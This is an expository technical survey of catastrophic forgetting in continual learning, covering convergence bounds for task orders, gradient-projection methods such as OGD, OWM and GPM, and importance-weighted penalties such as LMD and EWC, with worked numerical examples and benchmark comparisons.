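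But users want the final model, which might happen to be bad, and its error is much harder to bound. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that fitting a whole task amounts to a single gradient step on a modified error. They used this to get the first bound for random task orders that depends on neither the number of weights nor the number of distinct tasks, but the bound shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$. In April 2026 Dereziński and Dong improved the rate to $1/T^{3/4}$.

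The rate is now $1/T$. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) credit it to a follow-up by Dereziński and Dong and give a simpler proof. They compare the real training run with hypothetical runs that each skip one task. A run that skips a task is statistically the same as a run that is one task shorter, and applying the same later tasks to both runs never moves them further apart. This limits how much the error can change from one task to the next.

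One bound on expected forgetting after $T$ tasks, measured as half the squared error, is $10R^2|w^*|^2/T$, where $R$ is the maximum norm of an input. Forgetting can never exceed $R^2|w^*|^2/2$, so the bound is informative only beyond 20 tasks.

Tasks drawn at random from a finite collection eventually repeat, so either the randomness or the repetition might explain why forgetting falls. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues separates the two by shuffling a collection and showing each task once. Even without repetition, forgetting tends to zero as the sequence grows. For the 91 rotating inputs, their result limits the expected average squared error to 0.044 in a shuffled order, compared with 0.49 in the gradual order.

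The guarantee for shuffled tasks is much weaker for models with very many weights, because the version that doesn't depend on the number of weights becomes informative only after about 38,000 tasks. Evron and colleagues also warn that many standard tests of forgetting use randomly generated sequences, which may make a method look better than it is. Real tasks often change gradually, as the rotating inputs do.

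A fixed cycle also prevents catastrophic forgetting in the long run, but the worst case depends on the number of distinct tasks. For a cycle of $m$ tasks, Evron and colleagues (2022) bounded worst-case forgetting between $m^2/(24eT)$ and $m^2/\sqrt{T}$ when the inputs and $w^*$ have length at most 1. On a difficult collection of 128 tasks, they found less forgetting in random order than in cyclic order.

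A cyclic task order can converge faster than a random one. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) shows this for tasks of one example each whose inputs overlap only weakly. Its bounds depend on the overlaps between the inputs and on their order. When the inputs are all parallel or all at right angles to one another, one cycle is enough to fit every example.

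In all these results, the LMS rule recovers old answers only when it is trained again on the old tasks, or on enough tasks like them. Peng and Vidal attribute this to the rule's lack of memory, since it stores only the current weights. When old tasks don't recur and later ones don't resemble them, the smallest weight change reliably preserves old answers only if the inputs happen not to interfere. Methods that store directions from old tasks can remove this dependence.

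### Making the corrections smaller over time

Leaving part of each error uncorrected restrains change further. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}|w-w_{t-1}|^2$ to the error on task $t$, where $\lambda_t$ is now the penalty's strength. For a single example of length 1, this gives the LMS rule with $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda_t)$. Stopping after a limited number of gradient steps has a similar effect.

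With a well-chosen constant penalty, the expected error over all tasks provably shrinks as $\log T/T$ when tasks are drawn at random. With a penalty that grows over the sequence, it shrinks as $1/T$, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. Under a growing-penalty schedule for 100 single-example tasks, the model corrects 19% of the error on the first task but only 0.5% on the last. This small correction is enough because the tasks come from the same collection, so the model has already learned most of what it needs from the earlier ones. If the last task were unlike the others, the model would barely learn it.

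When their paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best rate required such a penalty. Schliserman and Koren showed that it does not. Their guarantee for plain full corrections also has a smaller constant, about 4.5 compared with 20. Both guarantees are upper limits, so they don't show which method forgets less on a typical sequence.

In a fixed cycle, the penalty improves the worst case. Without a penalty, the error can be as high as order $m^2/T$. Levinstein and colleagues list a 2025 result by Xufeng Cai and Jelena Diakonikolas in which a constant penalty reduces it to roughly $m/T$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

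### Conflicting tasks and nonlinear networks

Nearly everything above assumes that some weights fit every task. Suppose instead that two tasks require different outputs for the same input, 1 and −1. Alternating full corrections move the output back and forth between these values, so the model is always wrong by 2 on the previous task. With $\alpha=0.1$ the output settles close to 0, wrong by about 1 on both tasks, which halves the mean squared error.

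Schliserman and Koren's more general bound shows the same pattern. It contains a term that measures how strongly the tasks conflict at the best compromise, and with a constant step size this term does not shrink as training continues. Making the step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ reduces this term, but the excess error over the best compromise then falls only at about the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, do not assume that the tasks share a solution. They study online learning, where the model sees each example once, and measure forgetting by how far the weights move from each old task's best weights. For the best-behaved class of error functions, more data per task shrinks part of their bound on forgetting. Another part, which no amount of data removes, depends on the distance between the old tasks' best weights and the last task's.

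The task order that minimises their bound also depends on how much data each task has. It tends to space similar tasks apart when data is plentiful and keep them together when data is scarce. Their experiments with small image-classifying networks broadly agree with the theory, although such upper bounds cannot predict how much a particular network will forget.

In a nonlinear network, the guarantee that a correction never moves the weights farther from a solution shared by all tasks can fail. The weights that fit an example don't form a flat set, and the nearest point on a curved set may lie away from the shared solution. Suppose a model's output is the square of its only weight and should be 1. Both 1 and −1 fit, but other tasks need the weight to be 1. If the weight is currently −0.1, the smallest correction moves it to −1, and its distance from the shared solution rises from 1.1 to 2.

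Very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, and the linear results then apply approximately. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends part of the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

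## Updates confined to directions that old examples do not use

Engineers developed the affine projection algorithm to make signal-processing filters adapt faster. As Peng and Vidal describe it, the algorithm stores the $b$ most recent examples and makes the smallest weight change that fits the new example and all the stored ones. With $b=0$, it is the LMS rule with $\alpha=1$.

If the weights already fit the stored examples, whose inputs are $x_1,\dots,x_b$, the change solves

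$$\min_{\Delta}\ |\Delta|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\cdot x=e \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta\cdot x_i=0\ \text{ for every stored } x_i .$$

In the earlier two-weight example, the weights start at (1, 0). The old input (1, 0) uses only the first weight, so that weight must stay fixed, and the change to the second weight must lower the output for the new input (0.6, 0.8) by the full 0.6. Since 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6, the update is (0, −0.75), the harmless change that the LMS rule did not produce.

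Storing a single example can greatly reduce the error. On the 91 inputs that rotate one degree at a time, making only the smallest correction at each step left an average squared error of 0.49. A learner that also stores the previous example solves the whole sequence at the second input, because only the weights (0, 1) fit the first two examples together. That change has length 1, making it about 57 times as long as the LMS correction at the same point.

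Such long steps are risky when the data contain mistakes. If the second answer in that sequence were wrong by 0.01, the second weight would be wrong by 0.57. Exact protection magnifies an error in the new answer more when the new input is closer to the old ones.

### A projection matrix in place of the examples

Examples older than the last $b$ lose their protection, and keeping them all may take too much space or breach someone's privacy. But once the weights fit the old examples, the constraints depend only on the directions of the old inputs. A learner can therefore discard the examples and keep a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any vector the part that lies along old inputs. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that together span the old inputs, then

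$$Pg=g-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) proposes orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which projects the new task's gradient in this way before each step. In the two-weight example, the gradient of half the squared error is (0.36, 0.48), and removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.48). A step against this with learning rate 1 gives the weights (1, −0.48) and reduces the error on the new input from 0.6 to 0.216. Further steps approach (1, −0.75), and the old output stays at exactly 1.

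The proof that old responses stay fixed takes two lines. Since $P$ turns every old input into zero, for any step size $\eta$

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{\text{old}}\cdot(w-\eta Pg)&=x_{\text{old}}\cdot w-\eta\,(Px_{\text{old}})\cdot g\\
&=x_{\text{old}}\cdot w .
\end{aligned}$$

After learning an example, the learner computes $Px$, rescales it to length 1 and adds it to the list of protected directions.

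OGD leaves the step size to the trainer. Min, Ahn and Azizan (2022), in *One-Pass Learning via Bridging Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Recursive Least-Squares*, choose the size that removes the new error in one step. Their method, ORFit (orthogonal recursive fitting), makes the change

$$\Delta=\frac{e}{|Px|^2}\,Px ,$$

which is the full LMS correction with $Px$ in place of $x$. In the example, the step size is 1/0.64 = 1.5625. The oversized correction in the previous section had the same step size but no projection, so it also moved the first weight and spoiled the old answer.

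### The smallest total change

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) defines a learner that keeps the set of all weight settings that are optimal for every task so far. For each new task, it searches only that set and keeps the settings that work best for the new task. If some setting is optimal for all the tasks, it is never excluded, so the learner forgets nothing.

They also show that no smaller memory is always enough, because a later task may need exactly the weights that a learner discarded from the set. Nobody can compute the set for a deep network, which is why the learner is called "ideal". For a linear model, one solution and a basis for the unused directions describe the set completely.

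Full-memory affine projection, the ideal continual learner and ORFit all reach the same minimum-norm solution in a linear model, which is the weight vector of smallest length that fits every example so far. Peng and Vidal prove this for learners that start from zero and see one example per task, when some weights fit every example and no input is a linear combination of earlier ones. Each step projects the weights onto a smaller flat set inside the previous one, and projecting onto nested flat sets in turn ends at the same point as projecting once onto the last.

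So although each step is at least as long as the LMS correction from the same weights, the steps add up to the smallest total change that fits every example. The minimal disturbance principle works here if "smallest" refers to the total change and every old example remains a constraint. Min and colleagues prove the same for ORFit from any starting weights, and note that ordinary gradient descent approaches this solution only after many passes through the data.

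When tasks conflict, perfectly protecting the old one gets in the way of learning the new one. If the same input should give 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, the ideal continual learner keeps answering 1 indefinitely. Peng and colleagues call such a learner "obsessed with the past", and OGD and related methods fail in the same way.

The guarantee covers only the stored inputs and their linear combinations. The response to an unseen input $z$ can still shift by up to $|\Delta|\,|Pz|$. In the example, the input (0.8, −0.6) is fairly similar to the old one, with a cosine of 0.8. The change confined to unused directions raises its output by 0.45, whereas the LMS correction would have left it unchanged.

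### Protecting a network layer by layer

In a deep network, the output for an old example depends on all the weights. Farajtabar and colleagues store the gradient of this output for each protected example. The gradient lists how fast the output would change with each weight. They don't use the gradient of the error because it is close to zero on examples the network already gets right, so it contains little information about what to protect.

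The stored gradients go out of date as later training moves the weights, so the protection is only approximate and requires small steps.

Two other methods protect the inputs to each layer instead. In *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced orthogonal weight modification (OWM), which keeps one projection matrix per layer and updates it after each task. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) introduced gradient projection memory (GPM), which stores a list of important directions for each layer.

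Projection at every layer can protect old outputs exactly. The first layer multiplies an old input by its weights, and every permitted change to those weights is at right angles to that input, so the weighted sums stay the same. The layer's output is a fixed function of those sums, so it doesn't change either. That output is the second layer's input, and permitted changes to the second layer's weights are at right angles to it, so the same argument applies to each layer up to the final output. Peng and Vidal give this as a formal induction. Unlike the argument for OGD, it holds for steps of any size, because each layer's old inputs never change.

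The proof requires that nothing else in the network changes. Saha and colleagues therefore used no bias terms (constants added to each sum) and fixed the network's normalisation settings after the first task. When each task had its own output layer, they did not restrict updates to that layer.

In practice, OWM also protects less than the proof assumes. Zeng and colleagues update its matrices with the average input of each training batch, which doesn't protect the individual examples. They also include a small constant, $a$, that makes the projection inexact. If the old inputs have total squared size $s$ along some direction, OWM keeps a fraction $a/(s+a)$ of any update in that direction. With $a=1$ and 99 old inputs of length 1 along the same direction, it keeps 1% of the update.

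### Running out of free directions

A layer with $n$ inputs has only $n$ independent input directions, however many units it contains. If 100 old examples produce linearly independent inputs to a layer with 100 inputs, its projection matrix becomes zero and the layer stops learning. This is a small number of examples compared with the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

In a linear model whose tasks share a solution, running out of unused directions is harmless. Any new input is then a combination of old ones, so its correct output is the same combination of old outputs, which the weights already produce. This does not hold for deep networks, because layer-by-layer protection fixes the activations that the early tasks happened to produce, and later tasks may need different ones.

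OGD has more directions available, because it works in the space of all the weights together, but it also has more directions to avoid. Fully protecting one MNIST task with ten outputs can involve up to 600,000 gradients, while the network that Farajtabar and colleagues used has about 90,000 weights. They kept 200 gradients per task and found that storing more gave diminishing returns.

GPM saves space by approximating, so it loses the exact guarantee. After each task, it passes a sample of examples through the network and ranks the directions of each layer's inputs by how much of the inputs' total squared length lies along them. It then protects the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of that total, such as 95% or 99%. Because the threshold applies to squared length, leaving 5% unprotected means that an input can typically have a component outside the protected directions equal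 to 22% of its length.

Raising the threshold protects old tasks better but leaves less room for new ones. Saha and colleagues found that GPM had closed 78% of the directions to further updates after training on five unrelated image datasets in turn. They acknowledge that dissimilar tasks fill the memory faster, and that the network can learn nothing new once the memory is full. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding layers or softening the projection when this happens.

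*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) relaxes GPM's rule that updates along a direction are either blocked or left unchanged. In each layer, it blocks updates along the direction that old inputs use most and reduces updates along the others according to their importance to those inputs. This keeps more of each new gradient but allows some change in the responses to old inputs.

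*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that strict projection also prevents new training from improving performance on old tasks. An older method, gradient episodic memory, requires only that the error on stored examples does not rise, so it allows updates that reduce that error. Peng and colleagues reply that such improvement matters only if the learner solved the old tasks imperfectly. Large networks trained for a limited time usually solve them imperfectly.

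### The original benchmark results

The first OGD experiments used small networks on variants of MNIST. In one, each of five tasks used its own fixed shuffle of the image pixels. After training on all five, OGD scored 79.5% on the first task, compared with 60.6% for plain sequential training and 93.2% for mixed training. OGD learned the last task as well as plain training did, with both scoring 92.4%. On tasks that rotated the digits, all the methods Farajtabar and colleagues tried failed badly once the angle exceeded 90 degrees.

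OWM's early results were more striking. Zeng and colleagues taught a classifier the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one class at a time. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when it learned all the classes together and 4.3% with plain sequential training. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the corresponding figures were 93.5%, 97.5% and 35.9%.

In these tests, the method protected only the final classifier. A separate network, trained beforehand and then fixed, turned each image into a list of features, so the hardest part of the learning was over before the sequence began. When that network had been trained on only 500 of the Chinese characters, accuracy on the other 3,255 was nearly 80%. That is still impressive, but some of the headline accuracy came from the earlier training.

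Saha and colleagues compared the three methods in networks that learned their own features. They used ten pixel-shuffled MNIST tasks and ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 tests were task-incremental.

| Method | Shuffled MNIST: final accuracy | Shuffled MNIST: forgetting score | CIFAR-100: final accuracy | CIFAR-100: forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
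| OGD | 82.6% | 14 points | not tested | not tested |
| OWM | 90.7% | 1 point | 50.9% | 30 points |
| GPM | 93.9% | 3 points | 72.5% | 0 points |
| Mixed training | 96.7% | – | 79.6% | – |

OWM forgot least on shuffled MNIST but did very badly on the photographs, which needed a convolutional network (one that applies the same small set of weights across the whole image). GPM forgot nothing on the photographs but finished 7 points below mixed training, so it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

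On shuffled MNIST, GPM also used about 400 times less memory than OGD and trained in 245 seconds instead of 1,658. In a class-incremental test, however, a method that rehearsed old data did better than GPM.

### Selective projection in 2026

Selective forgetting-aware optimisation (SFAO), described by Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, is designed to use less memory and block fewer useful updates. It compares each layer's new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and takes the highest cosine similarity. It applies the new gradient unchanged if that similarity is high, projects it if the similarity is moderate, and discards it if the similarity is low.

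Their argument that accepted updates are safe has a gap, because a high maximum similarity shows only that the new gradient agrees with at least one stored gradient, and it may still conflict with others. For example, a gradient with similarities of 0.96 and −0.2 to the gradients of two old tasks would pass unchanged and raise the error on the second task.

Each test consisted of five runs, with two passes through the training data for each task. The results on Split MNIST show that strict protection can have serious drawbacks.

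| Method | First task | Last task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 67.4% | 91.0% | 75.7% |
| OGD | 99.9% | 42.7% | 68.0% |
| SFAO | 93.6% | 86.8% | 80.5% |

OGD kept its accuracy on the first task almost perfectly but learned the last so badly that its average fell below that of plain training. (The paper's text ranks OGD above SFAO on this test, but its accuracy figures show the reverse.) OGD probably learned the last task badly because the digits share a small number of useful directions, which the early tasks had already used. It had not run out of directions altogether, since the reported memory use implies that it had stored roughly 600 gradients in a network with over 600,000 weights. A method that penalises changes to important weights averaged 97.0%, well above both.

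SFAO needed 154 megabytes for its stored gradients on Split MNIST, compared with 1,442 for OGD. The difference was larger on five pixel-shuffled tasks, where SFAO needed 155 megabytes and OGD needed 7,278, because SFAO limits how many gradients it stores. But on three such tasks, neither method had a higher average accuracy than plain sequential training, and all three methods scored between 79% and 81%.

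On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a large convolutional network, OGD reached 71.4% on the last task, compared with 58.1% for SFAO and 46.8% for plain training. But on the first nine tasks, OGD and plain training both averaged 9.8%, and SFAO averaged 11.2%. Singh and colleagues had capped OGD at 1,000 stored gradients on this dataset. The network has tens of millions of weights, so this cap left most of the old behaviour unprotected.

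### Projection in language models

The memory OGD needs grows with the size of the model and the number of tasks. Each stored gradient has one number per weight, so 200 gradients take as much space as 200 copies of the model. *FOGO* (2026) calls this prohibitive for large models and compresses updates with random projections, which reduce the number of entries in long vectors while roughly preserving the distances between them.

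Layer-by-layer projection needs fewer computing resources. A layer with $n$ inputs needs a matrix of $n^2$ numbers, often about as many as the layer has weights. Even so, *Beyond Retention* (2026) considers computing and storing such matrices infeasible for the largest models, and *iGSP* (2026) objects to the computation needed to extract directions from huge collections of layer inputs.

Capacity limits this method more than memory does. A language model reads text as tokens (words or word fragments), and each token gives every layer its own input vector. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, 4,096 tokens, or about six pages of text, can use up every direction. The method therefore can't exactly protect everything such a model learned from its training data, and designers have to choose what to protect.

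These methods often have to choose update directions without the original data, which the model's developer may not have released. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to infer the gradients that further training should avoid. *Beyond Retention* probes the model with a small set of anchor examples. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself, leaving far fewer directions to track.

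*OPLoRA* (2025) finds the directions in which each original weight matrix acts most strongly, treats them as holding the old knowledge, and keeps the LoRA update away from them. The simplest form of the method only stops the update from adding anything to the strongest output directions, which does not keep old outputs fixed. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, and the method protects the first output. An update can still add 5 times the first input to the second output, so the response to (1, 0) changes from (10, 0) to (10, 5). *OPLoRA* therefore aims to preserve the input direction, output direction and strength of each dominant component together. It does not protect old examples that depend on the weaker components.

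The directions a designer chooses may not stay the right ones. *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (2025) identifies drift in these directions during training as a key weakness of earlier methods. Its method updates the record of the directions as the model changes. OGD had the same problem in small networks, where its stored gradients became outdated.

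*Muon-OGD* (2026) changes how projection measures the size of an update. Ordinary projection finds the permitted step closest to the gradient in straight-line distance. *Muon-OGD* combines projection with an optimiser based on the spectral norm, the most an update can change a layer's output for any input of length 1. Two updates of equal straight-line length can have very different spectral norms, since one may act on only one input direction while the other spreads its effect over thousands.

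## Penalising changes to the weights that matter most

Projection methods block changes in some directions and allow all others. A gentler approach penalises changes to each weight according to its importance weight, which measures how much performance on earlier data suffers when that weight changes. The learner looks for the update that corrects the new example with the smallest total penalty, which may not be the shortest update.

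If $c_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, the change solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_i c_i\,\Delta_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\cdot x=e,$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{e}{\sum_j x_j^2/c_j}\cdot\frac{x_i}{c_i}.$$

With every $c_i$ equal to 1, this is the LMS rule with $\alpha=1$. Otherwise the correction shifts towards the less important weights.

The curvature of the error on the old examples suggests how important each weight is. Once training on those examples has finished, the gradient of their error is close to zero, so changing each weight $i$ by a small amount $\Delta_i$ raises the error by about $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Keeping only the terms with $i=j$ leaves a sum of squared changes, each multiplied by $\tfrac12 H_{ii}$, so the curvature $H_{ii}$ serves as the importance of weight $i$.

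In the earlier two-weight example, the weights are (1, 0), the old input is (1, 0) and the new input (0.6, 0.8) has an error of −0.6. The old answer doesn't depend on the second weight, but an importance of zero would mean dividing by zero, so let the importance weights be 1 and 0.01. The sum in the formula is then 0.36 + 64 = 64.36, and the change is (−0.0056, −0.7458). The old answer falls only to 0.994, compared with 0.64 under the LMS rule, although this change is about a quarter longer than the LMS change. As the second importance weight shrinks towards zero, the update approaches the projection update, (0, −0.75).

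### Learning with minimal degradation

Ruiz de Angulo and Torras (1991), in *Minimally disturbing learning*, applied this idea to networks with hidden layers. They wanted to fit a new pattern exactly while raising the error on the old patterns as little as possible. They developed the method further in *On-Line Learning with Minimal Degradation in Feedforward Networks* (1995), where they call it learning with minimal degradation (LMD).

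LMD is meant to preserve old behaviour, but checking every candidate change against all the old patterns would be slow. It therefore uses a weighted sum of squared weight changes in place of the old error. The standard version sets each weight's importance to the absolute curvature of the old error, plus a small constant to avoid zeros. A coarse version sets every importance to 1 and so looks for the nearest weights that fit the new pattern.

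Hidden layers make the problem harder, because many combinations of hidden activity can produce the right output. LMD searches over these combinations instead of over the weights. It fixes the network's input and output to those of the new pattern and starts each hidden unit's activity in the middle of its range. Once all the activities are fixed, each unit can be solved separately. The formula above gives the change to its incoming weights that produces its assigned activity with the smallest penalty. In the coarse version, each unit's step is exactly the Widrow–Hoff rule.

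Suppose unit $j$ needs its weighted sum to change by $\varepsilon_j$, and its inputs are $y_k$. The cheapest way to do this costs

$$\frac{\varepsilon_j^2}{\sum_k y_k^2/c_{jk}} .$$

LMD adds up these costs over all the units and adjusts the hidden activities by gradient descent until the total stops falling, and only then changes the weights. The new pattern fits exactly at every stage of the search, so LMD never has to trade accuracy on that pattern against damage to the old ones. The search also adjusts far fewer values than a search over the weights would, because there are far fewer hidden units than weights, and it usually took fewer cycles than there were patterns in the training set.

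### Distance, damage and the learning rate

Ruiz de Angulo and Torras tested LMD on small networks trained on random patterns. In a network with 32 inputs, 12 hidden units and 4 outputs that already held 10 patterns, adding another raised the average error on the old ones by 0.018 with the coarse version and 0.012 with the standard version. When the network held 25 patterns, the increases were 0.032 and 0.028. Using curvature information helped less when the network held more patterns because the importance weights had become more uniform, so few weights could change without much effect on the old patterns.

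Applying LMD first also reduced the work of later training on all the patterns together. In the network with 25 old patterns, it shortened the path gradient descent then took by about two fifths.

Another experiment compared LMD with backpropagation by training the same network, already holding 10 patterns, on a new one using backpropagation at various learning rates. Lower rates left the weights closer to where they started, and the distance approached 0.69 as the rate approached zero. The damage to the old patterns rose almost linearly with distance. The time needed to relearn everything afterwards rose much faster, and its curve looked exponential.

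The coarse version of LMD moved the weights the shortest distance, as its design guarantees. The standard version moved them a long way but still did by far the least damage. Straight-line distance predicted damage well among the backpropagation runs, whose update directions took no account of the old patterns, but it no longer did so once the method took those patterns into account.

They argue that the learning rate has this effect because the gradient usually leads towards one of the nearest solutions, but large steps depart from its path and can end up on a path to a more distant one. To test a faster remedy than tiny steps, they used an algorithm that takes the largest steps it can while still following the curve of the gradient's path. It reached a distance of 0.693 in 27 cycles, about half as many as backpropagation needed to reach the same distance. Researchers have since studied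 how the learning rate affects forgetting in much larger models.

A network's resistance to damage also depends on how its earlier training ended. In one comparison, training with a higher learning rate brought the error to a third of the level reached with a lower rate, but left a very large gradient. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras warn that with such a gradient, even a minimal weight change would cause catastrophic forgetting. They recommend training on the old patterns for as long as possible, with cautious steps at the end, before adding anything new.

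These experiments added single patterns to small networks, so they say little about long sequences of tasks.

### Two limits on harmless learning

Ruiz de Angulo and Torras also explained why a method that adds new patterns quickly and never disturbs the old ones is very unlikely to exist. Fitting a set of patterns with a network of fixed size is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If a procedure could add any pattern in roughly constant time without disturbing the others, repeating it would fit the whole set in time proportional to the number of patterns.

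The other limit is that when the network cannot fit every pattern, fitting a new one exactly can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose a model can output only one constant number, and the right answer is 0 for nine old examples and 10 for a new one. Leaving the output at 0 gives a total squared error of 100. Fitting the new example exactly raises the total to 900, while the best compromise, an output of 1, gives 90.

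They thought LMD was best suited to problems where old patterns gradually lose their relevance, such as predicting a changing time series. They also suggested correcting only part of a large error, but left this for future work.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses a penalty in place of the exact constraint, so it can leave part of the new error uncorrected. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it for whole tasks instead of single patterns. After task A has left the weights at $w^A$, training on task B minimises

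$$E_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^A)^2 ,$$

where $E_B$ is the error on task B and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer for weights with a larger importance $F_i$. These importance weights come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate them, the trainer takes the gradient of the log-probability of the answer on each old example, squares each entry and averages over the examples. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix equals the curvature of the error, so EWC and the standard version of LMD aim to use nearly the same importance weights.

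EWC also has a Bayesian interpretation. The data for task A make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and these probabilities serve as the starting belief for task B:

$$\log p(w\mid A,B)=\log p(B\mid w)+\log p(w\mid A)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is minus the error on task B. The second contains everything the old data can contribute, so a learner with its exact value would no longer need the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so EWC approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. When the old data determine a weight precisely, its curve is narrow and its $F_i$ is large.

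An earlier method, described in *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* (2002), used noise to approximate the old error surface and combined it with the error on the new material. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this too slow for large networks. The computation EWC needs grows only in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of examples.

The first tests of EWC used pixel-shuffled MNIST tasks. With plain training, a network that learned three of these tasks in sequence forgot the earlier ones. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. EWC let the network remember old tasks and learn new ones well, and its error rate grew only modestly over longer sequences.

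They also trained a single agent on sets of ten Atari games. The maximum total score was 10, which meant at least human level on every game. The agent's total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with it the agent learned several games, though it scored less than ten separately trained networks. The penalty wasn't the only protection for old skills, because the agent also returned to the games several times, kept a store of recent experience for each and had a few parameters reserved for each.

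Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a weakness in EWC's estimates of which weights matter. They added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates contained useful information. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did just as much harm as noise that mostly avoided the important weights. They concluded that EWC was overconfident that some weights were unimportant.

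### Later tests of the importance weights

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again forgot less than plain training or an equal penalty on every weight, but it didn't match the accuracy in the original paper. Over ten shuffled-pixel tasks, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task. Its advantage was broader when the tasks rotated the digits. In another test of EWC, *Fishers for Free* (2025) found that scaling the penalty by each weight's importance worked significantly better than penalising every weight equally.

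A more serious problem is that the importance weights can nearly vanish when a network has learned a task well. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace this to the squared gradients used to calculate them. In a classifier's last layer, the gradient for the right class is proportional to $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. When $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the squared factor falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, and the penalty becomes much weaker.

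Part of this fall is an estimation error. The corresponding factor in the true curvature is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.09 to about 0.001, or 90-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The two differ because the squared gradients use only the recorded right answers, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over all the answers the network might give. But even the true curvature is small here, because the error surface is nearly flat around a confident right answer. A small change to the weights is therefore harmless, but a large one can move them out of the flat region.

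Ruiz de Angulo and Torras had seen something similar in 1995. They tested alternative importance weights based on squared gradients, adapted from earlier work. These worked well while the network still had some error on the old patterns. When that error was very low, adding a new pattern raised it by more than 0.2, compared with about 0.03 in a less trained network. Their advice to train for as long as possible suits importance weights based on curvature but can be harmful with those based on squared gradients.

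The problem also arises in practice. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), importance weights calculated after training had converged made the penalty only about a ten-thousandth the size of the main error. The remedy was to calculate them earlier, at the tenth pass through the data.

Liu and Chang's own remedy is to reverse the sign of the classifier's raw scores when calculating importance, so that a confident right answer looks like a confident wrong one and produces a large gradient. The resulting importance values no longer estimate curvature, so the case for the method depends on test results. They trained a model on four tasks in sequence, each combining images and text.

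| Task, in order of training | EWC: accuracy just after learning | EWC: accuracy at the end | Reversed scores: just after learning | Reversed scores: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 67.9% | 18.7% | 67.7% | 33.6% |
| Checking statements against pairs of photographs | 72.9% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| Judging whether an image supports a statement | 74.6% | 41.8% | 74.6% | 50.9% |
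| Commonsense questions about images | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

The change reduced forgetting without making the new tasks harder to learn, but accuracy on the first task still halved. In class-incremental tests, it also beat standard EWC by wide margins.

A network of fixed size can hold only so much, however well the penalty measures each weight's importance. Suppose every task is equally sensitive to a weight but has a different best value for it. If the penalty gives each past task the same importance as the new one, the $t$-th task moves the weight only $1/t$ of the way to that task's best value. *NORACL* (2026) derives this kind of decline for EWC in a fixed-size network and responds by adding units as tasks accumulate.

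### Other ways to estimate importance

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, estimate each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, synaptic intelligence (SI) multiplies the weight's change by the downward slope of the error along that weight, to approximate how much the change reduced the error. To get the weight's importance, SI adds up these reductions over the task and divides by the square of the weight's overall change.

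The division connects this measure to curvature. If the error is $\tfrac12 c\,d^2$ when a weight is a distance $d$ from its best value, moving it to that value reduces the error by that amount. Dividing by $d^2$ leaves $\tfrac12 c$, half the curvature. Because the measure uses the whole path, it can be nonzero even when the gradient is small at the end. In practice, each step uses a small sample of the data, so the estimates are noisy and can be negative. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) sets negative values to zero.

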